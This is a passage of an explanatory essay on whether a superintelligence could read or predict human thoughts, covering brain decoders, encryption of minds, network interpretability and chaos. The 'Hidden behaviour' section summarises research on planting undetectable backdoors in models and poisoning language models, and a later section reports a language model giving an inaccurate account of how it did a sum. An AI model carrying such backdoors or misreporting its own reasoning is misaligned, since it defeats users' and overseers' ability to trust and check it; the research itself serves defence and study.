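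### Silent speech

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) came closer to decoding private thought. The study involved four people who could not speak intelligibly because of a stroke or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Each had two to six small 64-electrode arrays in the motor cortex.

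In a first test, one participant silently said words from a list of seven, imagining the movements of her mouth, and a decoder picked the right word 73 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time. When she tried to say the words aloud, the decoder was right 98 per cent of the time. Silent speech produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker.

Three of the participants then silently said whole sentences after seeing them on a screen. The researchers trained the decoders on up to an hour of this silent speech, combined with earlier recordings of attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. Only two participants tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and their error rates ranged from 26 to 54 per cent.

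In these tests, the participants knew which words they were supposed to say. The researchers also tested whether inner speech could be decoded when nobody had asked for it. They had one woman memorise three arrows and then reproduce them with a joystick. A decoder using signals from the speech area of her motor cortex identified each arrow's direction with above-chance accuracy, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. It could not do this when she had to remember only one arrow, or when she saw the sequence as a drawing of connected lines. The signal also became stronger when the researchers told her to memorise the arrows in words.

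In another task, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour on a screen. The decoder produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. For this task, the researchers used a language model that treated every number separately, so the rising order could not have come from learned counting patterns in the model.

The researchers had much less success with free thought. They asked participants to think about things such as a favourite film quotation or a favourite food. The decoder produced more words for the verbal prompts than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the sentences were gibberish. The researchers did not publish the outputs because they could not tell whether any of them represented what the participants had thought.

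The researchers also tested ways to keep inner speech private. One system ignored everything until the user silently said a keyword, and it detected whether the keyword was present with 98.75 per cent accuracy. In offline tests, they trained a decoder for attempted speech to output silence when the person was only speaking inwardly. But a designer who wanted to spy on a user could leave out both safeguards.

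### Remembered scenes

Some thoughts are not in words. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, scanned six people with fMRI while they watched short videos and later while they recalled them. He trained a decoder to convert brain activity into the numbers that a language model assigns to a written caption. A second language model started from a meaningless placeholder and tried new words over 100 rounds, and the program kept the versions whose numbers best matched those decoded from brain activity.

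Horikawa scored the descriptions by comparing each one with the captions of 100 videos, so guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time. The descriptions matched the video that the person was watching about half the time. For recalled videos, accuracy was nearly 40 per cent in the best participants. These figures come from averages of five scans per video, but even descriptions from a single recall were comprehensible.

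Horikawa's decoder was almost as accurate without data from the brain's language areas. It also described the participants' memories in English, though all six were native speakers of Japanese. The decoder is therefore unlikely to have been picking up sentences they were saying to themselves.

However, the participants were responding to a written cue by recalling videos that the researchers had shown them. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures. In every reconstruction that researchers scored against an image, the person was also recalling a picture they had already seen. Even then, the five decoders with comparable scores did 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points worse on imagined pictures than on pictures the person was looking at.

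If the woman imagines the flat she might rent abroad, there is no original picture to compare with the machine's reconstruction. She could say whether it looks right, but her mental image is vague and may change as she looks at the reconstruction.

### Brain signal or good guess?

A language model can write a plausible sentence without any brain data, so fluent output doesn't show that a decoder has extracted any information from the recording. The simplest control is to remove the brain data and see whether the decoder's score falls.

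Suvakovic and colleagues tested a decoder that fed fMRI scans into a language model, Llama 3.2. When it had to pick the next word of a story from 100 candidates, it was right 43 per cent of the time. It was still right about 43 per cent of the time when they replaced every scan with zeros, so the scans had not improved its answers.

Extra information can also come, less obviously, from how the recordings are divided. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a decoder on EEG and MEG from 723 people who were reading or listening, and found that it did about 50 per cent better when it processed all the words of a sentence together. For each word, it received three seconds of recording, starting when the word began. Most words are much shorter than that, so the recordings for neighbouring words overlapped. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) pointed out in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive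 Brain-to-Text* that the network could use the overlap to work out how long each word lasted. That narrows down what the word could be, since a short word like "the" takes less time to say than a long one.

In one test, a decoder had to identify words from a list of 50, using brain recordings from one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech.

| What the decoder received | Correct words |
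|---|---|
| MEG for all the words of a sentence together | 22.3% |
| An artificial signal with the same overlaps and no brain data | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| MEG for each word separately | 9.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 2% |

Only the 9.5 per cent is good evidence that the recordings contained information about particular words. Jayalath and Parker Jones found the same effect in 32 other people. Their corrected decoder processed each word separately and used a language model only afterwards, to choose a likely sentence. It reached a word error rate of 65.6 per cent with one recording per word, and 36.6 per cent when it combined five. But the task was fairly easy, because the vocabulary had only 92 words and the decoder received the number of words and the time each one began. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) gives 88 per cent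 as the best previous non-invasive word error rate for full sentences that people heard.

Another control is to run a decoder without its language model. Brain2Qwerty's second version had a word error rate of 55 per cent without the model and 39 per cent with it, so the brain signal provided much of the content. But the language model also raised the share of wrong characters from 28 to 31 per cent. When the signal was poor, it produced fluent sentences unrelated to the original. For one participant, "cars are not allowed on this road" came out as "had she not fallen down the stairs".

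Horikawa tested whether his language model was responsible for the structure of the descriptions. He trained decoders on captions with the words in random order, and the resulting descriptions still mentioned things from the videos but were incoherent. This suggests that the structure in the normal descriptions did not come from the language model alone. But he accepts that the decoder may favour common scenes, and he has not tested it on unusual ones such as a man biting a dog. *Brain-CLIPLM*, a study that decodes keywords from EEG before turning them into sentences, likewise reports sentence-specific information beyond what its language model could supply.

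Interpreting reconstructed images requires even more caution. Zhang, Liang and Zhou note that researchers have obtained convincing pictures from randomised brain data by generating many images and selecting the best ones.

A decoder can legitimately use a prior, as people do when they follow a conversation in a noisy room. But priors help most with ordinary thoughts and may conceal surprising ones, which are often the ones an observer most wants to know. A superintelligence that had read all of the woman's emails might correctly guess that she was leaning towards the job abroad. To find out whether it had also decoded her thoughts, one would have to give it someone else's brain recording and see whether its answer changed.

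### Predicting a choice before the person reports it

In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked people in an fMRI scanner to press a button with their left or right index finger whenever they liked, and then to report when they had become aware of their decision. According to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a decoder predicted which finger they would use with 55 to 60 per cent accuracy up to seven seconds before that moment, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The earliest information came from the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain.

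For *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011), Bode, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner. They found that the predictive patterns became more stable as the reported decision approached. Soon's group later extended the method to the more abstract choice between two arithmetic operations.

The decoding accuracy in these experiments is too low to establish the conclusion that *Free Will and Neuroscience* draws from them, that an unconscious process has already made the decision. A decoder would score 60 per cent if the brain had already settled on a finger but the scanner recorded the decision poorly. It would score the same if the person had not yet decided but was leaning 60:40 towards one finger, and the scanner recorded that leaning accurately. A much better recording could help to distinguish these cases.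 The accuracy of a decoder designed to detect a decision should approach 100 per cent if the decision already existed, but would stay near 60 per cent if the person was only leaning.

*Free will debates* also argues that early activity in these areas can be interpreted in more than one way. The timing is uncertain too, because it relies on people's own reports of when they decided. And people who choose between hands repeatedly fall into habits, such as switching too often, so their earlier presses alone may give some clue to the next one.

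In any case, the decoder provides very little information. A perfect prediction of a choice between two equally likely options is worth one bit, but a prediction with 60 per cent accuracy is worth only

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits.

The participants also had no reason to prefer either finger, whereas the woman has many reasons to prefer one job to the other. Her sister could probably predict Friday's decision better than this decoder predicts a button press.

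### Thoughts that no study has decoded

A superintelligence could read some of a person's thoughts without the complete physical state of their brain. Kunz and colleagues recovered silent sentences using at most a few hundred electrodes, and fMRI, which doesn't record individual neurons, has revealed the content of remembered videos. For thoughts like these, premise 2 requires only a partial description of the brain's activity. A recording of every neuron would probably allow far more accurate reading.

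But all these successes involve thoughts that researchers could check. None of these studies has turned a person's spontaneous inner monologue into accurate, intelligible sentences, or verified a picture that someone freely invented. None has decoded someone's reasons for an important decision, or a belief they were not thinking about. Even Horikawa's descriptions contain little about how a scene made the person feel, because he told the people who wrote his training captions to describe only what was visible.

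*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Jain, 2026) explains why inner monologue is hard to decode. Training a decoder in the usual way requires recordings paired with the right words, and nobody can collect such pairs for spontaneous thoughts. If researchers tell a person what to think, the thought isn't spontaneous, and if they ask afterwards, they have to rely on the person's memory and honesty. Jain used silent reading as a substitute, recording one person for about 49 hours with 19 electrodes on the scalp. The decoder extracted information about the words reliably above chance, and its performance was still improving as the data grew.

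A superintelligence might get around the shortage by training on thoughts it could check and applying what it learned to the rest. Kunz and colleagues' decoders for attempted speech provide some evidence that this can work, since they also performed above chance on silent speech. The superintelligence would still need to know whether its readings of spontaneous thoughts were correct. It could test them against Lewis's requirement that a person's thoughts should make sense of what they do. If it inferred on Monday night that the woman was composing an email to accept the job abroad, it could compare its version with the email she sent on Tuesday. If she decided not to send the email and never mentioned it to anyone, the superintelligence would have much less to check its reading against.

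## Whether thoughts can be computed from a fully known state

Suppose a superintelligence has measured the complete physical state of the woman's brain, in as much detail and at as many moments as it likes. It still has to infer from a very long list of numbers that she is leaning towards the job abroad. Premise 3 is that a computer can do this.

Decoders can already infer some thoughts from recordings that miss nearly everything in the brain. However, there is a serious argument that some possible minds would stay unreadable even to an observer who knew the state of every particle in them. Human minds are probably not among them, mainly because human brains have to control bodies.

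### Fixed but out of reach

The number of steps an efficient method needs grows only polynomially with the input size, n. A method that takes n³ steps needs 27 million for an input of size 300, which a phone can do in less than a second. An exponential method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the same input.

The distinction between polynomial and exponential time is only a rough guide to what is feasible. With one input for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, a method that takes n³ steps would need 10⁴² steps. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the Frontier supercomputer, it would take over two million times the age of the universe. An exponential search, however, is easy if n is only 30.

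Under Premise 1, getting from a brain state to a thought could take any number of steps. An encrypted email is an extreme example of a fact that is fixed but infeasible to work out. Suppose the woman sends her sister an email about the jobs, encrypted with a key her sister has published. Only her sister's private key can decrypt it. The encrypted text and the published key together determine what the email says, because only one message could have produced that text. An eavesdropper could in principle find the message by trying every private key.

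If the private key has 256 bits and no faster method exists, there are about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ keys to try. A computer that erased a single bit for each guess, in surroundings at 3 degrees above absolute zero, would need at least

1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules

by Landauer's principle. Someone would have to convert nearly 20 million suns entirely into energy to supply that. For a 512-bit key, all the matter in the observable universe would not come close. A computer that avoided erasing anything would escape the energy bill but would still have to carry out the steps. A quantum computer needs only about the square root of the number of guesses, and doubling the length of the key cancels that advantage. So even a superintelligence with as much computing power as physics allows could not break good encryption by brute force.

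A superintelligence might find a shortcut. Nobody has proved that any of the problems behind this kind of public-key encryption is hard. Cryptographers assume they are because experts have tried for decades to solve them efficiently and failed. If computers could efficiently find every answer they can efficiently check (the conjecture P = NP, which few experts believe), this encryption would fail.

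### Computing with hidden numbers

A mind has to keep running while it is encrypted, so hiding one requires a way to compute with encrypted data without ever decrypting it. Cryptographers call this *fully homomorphic encryption*. Three researchers at MIT proposed the idea in 1978, and Craig Gentry, then a graduate student at Stanford, found the first secure scheme in 2009.

American Scientist's *Alice and Bob in Cipherspace* (2012) explains the principle with a code that anyone could break. Doubling a number encrypts it, and halving the result decrypts it, so 3 and 5 become 6 and 10. Someone who has only the encrypted numbers can add them to get 16, which the owner halves to get 8, the right answer. Multiplication also requires halving the product before decryption: 6 × 10 / 2 = 30, which decrypts to 15.

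A toy version of a later scheme, which Marten van Dijk, Gentry and two colleagues invented in 2010, hides the numbers better. The key is a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, take a random multiple of 101, add a small random even number, then add the bit. Two encryptions of the bit 1 might be

7 × 101 + 4 + 1 = 712 and 9 × 101 + 2 + 1 = 912.

The key holder decrypts a number by dividing it by 101 and reading an odd remainder as 1 and an even remainder as 0. A worker without the key might receive 712 and 912, which both decrypt to 1. Their sum is 1,624, which leaves a remainder of 8 and so decrypts to 0. This is correct if adding 1 flips a bit, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Their product is 649,344, which leaves a remainder of 15 and so decrypts to 1, the correct answer for 1 × 1. These two operations are enough to build any computation, so the worker could run a whole program this way without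 learning any of the data.

Anyone could guess a key as small as 101, so real schemes use far larger numbers. They also depend on the small random additions. Without them, every encrypted 0 would be an exact multiple of the key, and Euclid's method for finding common divisors would soon reveal the key. The randomness also makes the same bit look different each time it is encrypted. This matters against quantum computers. Aaronson explains in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey* that a 2002 result showed they could break any fully homomorphic scheme that always encrypts the same data in the same way. Nobody knew how to use a quantum computer to break Gentry's randomised scheme.

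But the remainders grow. In the example, 5 and 3 became 8 and then 15, and once a remainder passes 101 the answer may be wrong. Gentry solved this by giving the worker an encrypted copy of the key and having the worker run the decryption procedure inside the encryption. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with a smaller error, and the worker never sees the bit or the key.

### A mind whose key is gone

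Jessica Taylor applied this to minds in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025, posted as jessicata). She credits the thought experiment to Scott Aaronson, who credits his former student Andy Drucker in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* Suppose someone runs an encrypted simulation of your brain and hides the only decryption key in another galaxy. Is the computer producing your consciousness, even though to everyone in this galaxy it seems to be turning random strings into other random strings?

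Taylor argues that it probably is, in a series of steps that a reader can accept or reject one at a time.

Her first few steps amount to supervenience under the laws of nature. Interactionist dualists will stop here.

She then assumes that a digital computer could be conscious, for instance if it ran a brain emulation. She relies partly on an argument by Chalmers. If surgeons replaced someone's brain bit by bit with a simulation that behaved the same way but had no experiences, the person's experience would have to fade gradually or vanish suddenly, while they went on saying nothing had changed. Both outcomes seem hard to believe. Someone who thinks only living tissue can be conscious, or that brains do something no computer can do, will reject this assumption.

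Next she assumes that secure homomorphic encryption is possible, even against quantum computers. This is the standard view among cryptographers, but it is unproven.

The most contentious step is the claim that a conscious program stays conscious when encrypted if the key is nearby. Taylor imagines a company that uses brain emulations as workers and encrypts them while they work, to get the results without anyone experiencing the job. She argues that it would be odd if encryption prevented the experience, since the decrypted results might include papers about consciousness. Someone could still accept that computers can be conscious but deny that encrypted ones are, though they would have to explain what the encryption removes.

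The last two steps move the key away and then destroy it. If the computer is conscious with the key beside it, moving the key a centimetre further away should make no difference, and the same holds for each further centimetre until the key is a light year away. If destroying the key then ended the computer's experience at once, that experience would depend on a distant event that couldn't yet have physically affected the computer. Anyone who denies that the computer stays conscious has to hold that consciousness depends on remote facts that make no difference to anything the computer does.

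That leaves a mind whose thoughts no observer could recover in a feasible time, even an observer who knew every physical fact, including every voltage in the computer, so premise 3 would be false for that mind.

An observer who knew the state of the whole universe might try to reconstruct the destroyed key from its traces, such as the heat it gave off when it burned. Taylor answers that a mind's present experience shouldn't depend on the distant past except through what it has left behind nearby. She also points out that the computer could have started in the same state by chance, though this is extremely unlikely, and then there would never have been a key to reconstruct.

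### Three ways out

Taylor finds this conclusion disturbing because the encrypted mind knows what it is experiencing, while nobody can efficiently derive that from the physical facts. She sees three possible explanations:

- **Mind exceeds reality.** Even someone who knew everything real, and had all the computing power that reality contains, could not efficiently work out what the mind is experiencing.
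- **Reality computes more than physics.** Our universe might run on something more powerful than any computer that one could build inside it, just as a laptop can run a simple simulated world and break codes that are secure within it.
- **Reality contains more information than physics.** Facts about minds might exist in addition to the facts about particles, so that nobody has to compute the first from the second.

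She finds the first the least intuitive and thinks the second has the fewest conceptual problems. If either of the last two is right, strict physicalism is false.

The choice among the three views hardly matters for a mind reader, since on all of them an observer who has only physical data and a physical computer cannot read the thoughts. Giving up physicalism is also probably unnecessary. J Bostock, replying to Taylor, found the first option the most natural and saw no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should allow anyone to compute its contents efficiently. Another commenter compared the case to a rainbow. The state of the air and light fixes how the rainbow looks, and if working out its appearance from the particles took too long, nobody would conclude that rainbows go beyond physics. Taylor replied that the rainbow problem isn't obviously hard, whereas encryption is hard by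 design.

Taylor's deeper worry is that if deriving an experience takes a hard computation, that computation ought to be happening somewhere. But the encrypted mind can think without being decrypted, because each thought follows from the one before by easy steps that the computer carries out. The hard computation is needed only to translate the thoughts for outsiders. Taylor's argument therefore seems to be a much better objection to premise 3 than to physicalism.

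Some people deny that the encrypted computer contains any thoughts to translate. In a comment on Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, Vanessa Kosoy informally sketches a theory in which the universe runs a program only if the universe's physical history would have been different had the program produced different outputs. She defines "would have been different" by what the agent can work out about the world. Without the decryption key, an agent can't predict how its choices would alter the encrypted computer's states, so on this theory it should not expect to have any experiences there. The theory makes the existence of a mind depend on what someone can calculate, which many people will find stranger than a mind that can't be read.

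Adele Lopez, another commenter on Taylor's post, suggested replacing the conscious mind with a simulated robot that senses a simulated room and draws simple conclusions about it. This avoids the dispute over consciousness. If someone encrypts the whole simulation and destroys the key, an observer can't efficiently find out what the robot has concluded, whether or not the robot feels anything.

### Could an observer climb inside?

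There is a way to read the encrypted thoughts without breaking the code. Many homomorphic encryption schemes have a public key that lets anyone encrypt new data. Aaronson describes a scenario from the physicist Daniel Gottesman in which Alice wants to read some encrypted emails but has only this public key. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload and lets it interact with the emails. The simulated Alice can then read the emails inside the encryption.

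A superintelligence could similarly encrypt a copy of itself and send it in to examine the hidden mind. If encrypted minds can think, the copy would know exactly what that mind was thinking. But its report would also be encrypted, and the original superintelligence would learn nothing from it without decrypting it, which would take as long as breaking the code.

Encryption can even give one computation two meanings. In the toy scheme, the number 5,257 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 101 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 103, so it decrypts to 1 with the first key and 0 with the second. Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, extend this to whole files. With one key, their encrypted computation simulates a person who hears somebody ask for their name, and with another, it simulates the person watching a cat play with yarn. Because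 they find no good answer to which experience the computation produces, they conclude that no simulation can be relied on to have the experiences of the person it imitates.

A less drastic answer is that the process produces both experiences. Wegloop and Vach object that almost any physical process would then contain many experiences, because one can interpret it as many computations. But someone has to construct the double meaning deliberately, and Wegloop and Vach's simplified scheme for doing so is not secure. Nobody has done this to an ordinary brain, so it remains extremely unlikely that one has a second sensible interpretation.

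### Why a human brain is different

Nobody fully understands how brains produce thoughts, and one reply to Taylor's post suggested that brains are therefore already encrypted in effect. However, an unfamiliar language is also hard to understand, yet people can learn it by watching how others use it. Good encryption removes the clues they would need to do this.

Another commenter on the post listed some of these clues. Someone trying to understand a brain can see what reaches its senses and what its muscles do. They can also notice when the brain returns to a similar state and how the two states differ. If the woman thinks about her father on Monday and again on Tuesday, many of the same neurons will probably be active. In an encrypted brain, sights, movements and repeated thoughts would all look like new random noise each time.

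The decoding experiments are direct evidence that at least some human thoughts are not encrypted. If brain activity were securely encrypted, no efficient decoder could do better than guessing, however much data it had. But Kunz and colleagues' decoder identified silently spoken words far more accurately than guessing would.

Encryption also wouldn't protect a mind that has a body. The woman's brain has to send her muscles usable signals, so if her thinking were encrypted, something between her thoughts and her tongue would need the key to decrypt the results. The observer has the complete state of her brain, and could have that of her body as well, so the key would be somewhere in the data. This is like Taylor's case with the key still beside the computer. The mind in Taylor's original case is unreadable, but it also can't communicate with anyone.

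Evolution had little reason to produce encryption, because encryption protects against someone who can inspect the machinery, and no predator or rival could ever read another animal's neurons. People do gain from hiding their intentions, but they can do that by keeping a straight face. Computing on encrypted data also takes much more work than ordinary computing. In 2012, American Scientist reported that a single bit could grow to thousands or even millions of bits when encrypted, and that Gentry's working system took half an hour for each step that reduced the accumulated errors. Later schemes are far faster, but still much slower than ordinary computing. The human brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so an animal whose brain needed even ten times as much energy would starve.

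The strongest known reason for thinking that a mind could be unreadable in principle does not apply to people. Some human thoughts may still be hard to compute from the brain's state, because a tangled system can be hard to interpret even if no one designed it to be.

### Hidden behaviour in a visible network

A milder kind of hiding doesn't need an encrypted mind. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or refuse loans. The network passes all the bank's tests, but the company has planted a *backdoor* that lets anyone with a secret key get any loan approved by altering a few unimportant digits of the application.

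Goldwasser and colleagues give two kinds of construction. The first works for any network and uses digital signatures, which are strings of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The network reverses its decision if certain digits in the application form a valid signature for the rest. Someone who can only submit applications and see the results cannot feasibly find even one application that triggers the reversal.

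The second hides the backdoor even from someone who has the whole network and its training data. It works for certain simple types of network, whose training begins with random numbers. The company follows the normal training procedure exactly but chooses numbers that look random but secretly share a pattern. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from one without a backdoor.

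So someone can know every number in a network and still have no practical way to find out how it would respond to certain inputs. This is a limit on reading dispositions, such as what the woman would do if her father cried on the phone. It is much less of a limit on reading current thoughts. The bank can run its network on any application and follow every step of the calculation, but it can't guess which application to try.

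A later result suggests that ordinary learning doesn't create such secrets. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a network only through the labels on its training examples. To plant a backdoor, the attacker's training procedure has to turn labelled examples into a network that recognises new triggers, which means learning the rule for recognising them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way either.

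Kaneko tested this on four language models, using two backdoors of the same general form. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker and the defender both succeeded as the number of examples grew. When finding the secret meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

Kaneko does not discuss brains, but the reasoning seems to apply to them in part. If the woman learned from hundreds of childhood episodes to give in to a certain tone of voice, a superintelligence with records of a similar number of episodes could probably learn the same rule. It would need examples of the tone as well as her brain state. Genes and chance also shape the brain, and the proof doesn't cover those. Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor also enters through something the proof doesn't cover, the random numbers at the start of training, but in that case somebody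 chose the numbers in order to hide something.

### A chip with nothing left to measure

In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested what their field's standard methods would reveal about a system whose state they knew completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s that ran early home computers and the Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, and a simulation gave them the state of each one at every moment. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's behaviours.

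In one experiment, they copied the way neuroscientists study brain damage by disabling each transistor in turn and checking which games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Those transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to use and another doesn't. But a neuroscientist who found neurons like that might conclude that some of them were specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

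They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to particular sights. They found some, though these transistors don't directly set the brightness. Other methods identified real features, such as the clock signal that synchronizes the chip's operations, but none came close to explaining how the chip works.

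This is good evidence that complete data can leave people confused, but weak evidence that a superintelligence would be confused too. Engineers understand this chip well, and enthusiasts built the simulation from photographs of it, so its physical structure contains enough information for someone with the right concepts to understand it.

It was also easy to find out what the chip was doing by running the simulation and looking at the screen. Similarly, a superintelligence that can run a copy of the woman's brain can have a simulated voice ask what she is thinking, then listen to the answer. It doesn't need a theory of how neurons represent jobs or fathers, because her own brain translates her thoughts into English, though an encrypted mind would give only an encrypted answer. For thoughts that she could put into words, satisfying premise 3 is therefore no harder than running her brain forward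 for a few seconds, however much computation that takes.

The question would interrupt the thought, and the copy might lie. But the superintelligence could return the copy to its starting state and ask again in many different ways. (If the copy is conscious, this would be horrible to do to it.) The superintelligence would still need another method for thoughts that she couldn't report, or would report wrongly without knowing it.

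### Networks whose every number is readable

Artificial neural networks are a better test than the chip, because nobody designed their inner workings. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network can do its task, and researchers then have to work out how it does it. They can read every number, record every internal signal, repeat a run exactly and change any part. This gives them every measurement that premise 2 could require.

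Researchers have almost completely worked out how some small neural networks compute their answers. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how one such network added numbers on a kind of clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 comes to 7. The network turned each number into angles around several circles, combined the angles using formulas from trigonometry and chose the answer that fitted best. To test this explanation, they removed parts of the network. Removing the parts they had identified as essential ruined its answers, while removing those they had identified as irrelevant did not.

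Large language models are much harder. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one called Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it never wrote down "Texas", but they found internal signals for Texas that led to signals for the answer, Austin. They confirmed this step by replacing the Texas signals with ones for California, which made the model answer Sacramento. They also found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, it had often picked the rhyming word before it began the line.

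They also found a case where asking the model would have misled them. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of signals to estimate the size of the answer and another to get the last digit right. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. People are often wrong about how they reach their conclusions too. So a copy of the woman might sincerely say she was leaning towards the job abroad because of the salary, when something else had swayed her.

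Later in 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied how the same model determines when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve, and other parts of the network compare that position with the line width. Someone trying to read the model's thoughts by looking for one signal per idea would have split this single quantity into many meaningless pieces.

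Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave a satisfying account of such a model's computation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. A superintelligence would find that work trivial, and nothing in these results suggests that the unexplained part is hard in the way that encryption is, though they don't rule it out.

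These networks are easier to interpret than brains in some ways but harder in one important way. A language model's numbers are exact, it stays the same between runs, and researchers know that no hidden chemistry affects its output. The woman's synapses change while she thinks, and nobody knows for certain which physical details matter. Researchers can also confirm a reading of a model by altering one signal and running it again, which they couldn't do with her brain without a very accurate simulation. But other people share most of her concepts and already have words for them, whereas a network may rely on quantities that nobody has had a reason to name.

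## How noise and chaos limit prediction of a brain

Premise 4 is that a computer can work out later states of a brain from its present one. Suppose a superintelligence measured the woman's brain on Monday as finely as physics allows, and has a perfect theory of how neurons work. Its forecast will still start with small errors, because no measurement is exact, and random events in her brain will keep adding new ones. How far ahead it can predict depends on how fast these errors grow.

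### Telling noise from chaos

*Noise* means disturbances that a description of a system can't track and so has to treat as random. For example, when a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse often fails to release any chemical. Whether it releases any depends on the jostling of a small number of molecules, so a model that tracks neurons but not molecules can give only the probability of release.

*Chaos*, the exponential growth of tiny differences in the starting state, does not require randomness. Bricmont gives an example in which each step multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops the digit before the decimal point. Starting from 0.31415926, this gives 0.1415926, then 0.415926, and so on. The rule is deterministic, but each step removes the first decimal digit, so someone who knows the starting number to eight digits will know nothing about its value after eight steps.

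You can tell noise from chaos by comparing two copies of a system. If they start in exactly the same state, they will stay identical when the system is chaotic but has no noise. Noise will make them differ, because different random events happen to each. If the copies start very slightly apart, the gap grows exponentially in a chaotic system, but noise alone doesn't have this effect. For example, a marble in a gently shaken bowl will jiggle near the bottom wherever it started.

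A system with both noise and chaos is the hardest to predict. Noise keeps adding small errors and chaos enlarges them, so even perfect knowledge of the starting state would not be enough to predict its behavior.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The *Lyapunov time* of a chaotic system is the time in which an error grows by a fixed factor, here a factor of two. It is also the time in which an observer loses one bit of information about the system. After a time t, an initial error has grown by a factor of 2 to the power of t divided by the Lyapunov time. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the observer can tolerate. Solving for t gives the *prediction horizon*:

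horizon = Lyapunov time × log₂(tolerated error / initial error).

Better measurements lengthen the forecast only slowly, because its length grows with the logarithm of their precision. Halving the initial error extends the forecast by one Lyapunov time, however good the measurement already was.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simple case. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with radius R, that stand a distance L apart. Suppose the ball's path would miss the centre of a disk by a distance b. It hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db further out, hits a part of the disk that is tilted by an extra angle dθ = db/(R cos θ). Reflection doubles this angle, so the two paths leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other. By the time the balls reach the next disk,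 the distance between them is at least

2L dθ = 2L db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db.

With disks of radius 2 centimetres that stand 5 centimetres apart, the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres ≈ 2.4 centimetres.

That is more than the radius of a disk, so the observer can't even say whether the ball will hit the next one.

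Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because the uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. This limit on precision is too strict. A pinball weighs about 80 grams, and for something that heavy the principle alone would allow a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer. The vibrating atoms in the ball's surface would spoil the forecast before the uncertainty principle did. But the mistake hardly matters, because a measurement ten million times more precise would add only ten bounces.

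Now take a group of neurons with a Lyapunov time of 10 milliseconds. Measuring their state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by

10 milliseconds × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 0.1 seconds.

If errors kept growing at that rate, they would double about 35 million times between Monday and Friday. A forecast for Friday would need a Monday measurement accurate to about ten million decimal places, and the uncertainty principle rules out all but the first few.

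The formula may even overestimate how far ahead prediction is possible, because it assumes that small errors grow at the same rate as large ones. Physics Today's *the real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* describes the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's proposal that fluids with motion on many scales may have a prediction horizon that no improvement in the initial measurement can extend. Suppose that an error takes a day to spread from small eddies to larger ones, half a day to reach those small eddies from even smaller ones, a quarter of a day at the scale below that, and so on. The total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... days never exceeds two, however small the eddy in which the error began.

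Errors in the positions of molecules in water become large within about a picosecond, while errors in neurons' spikes take milliseconds to spread. A superintelligence that already knew the state of every neuron could therefore probably predict the brain hardly any further ahead by measuring the molecules as well.

### One extra spike

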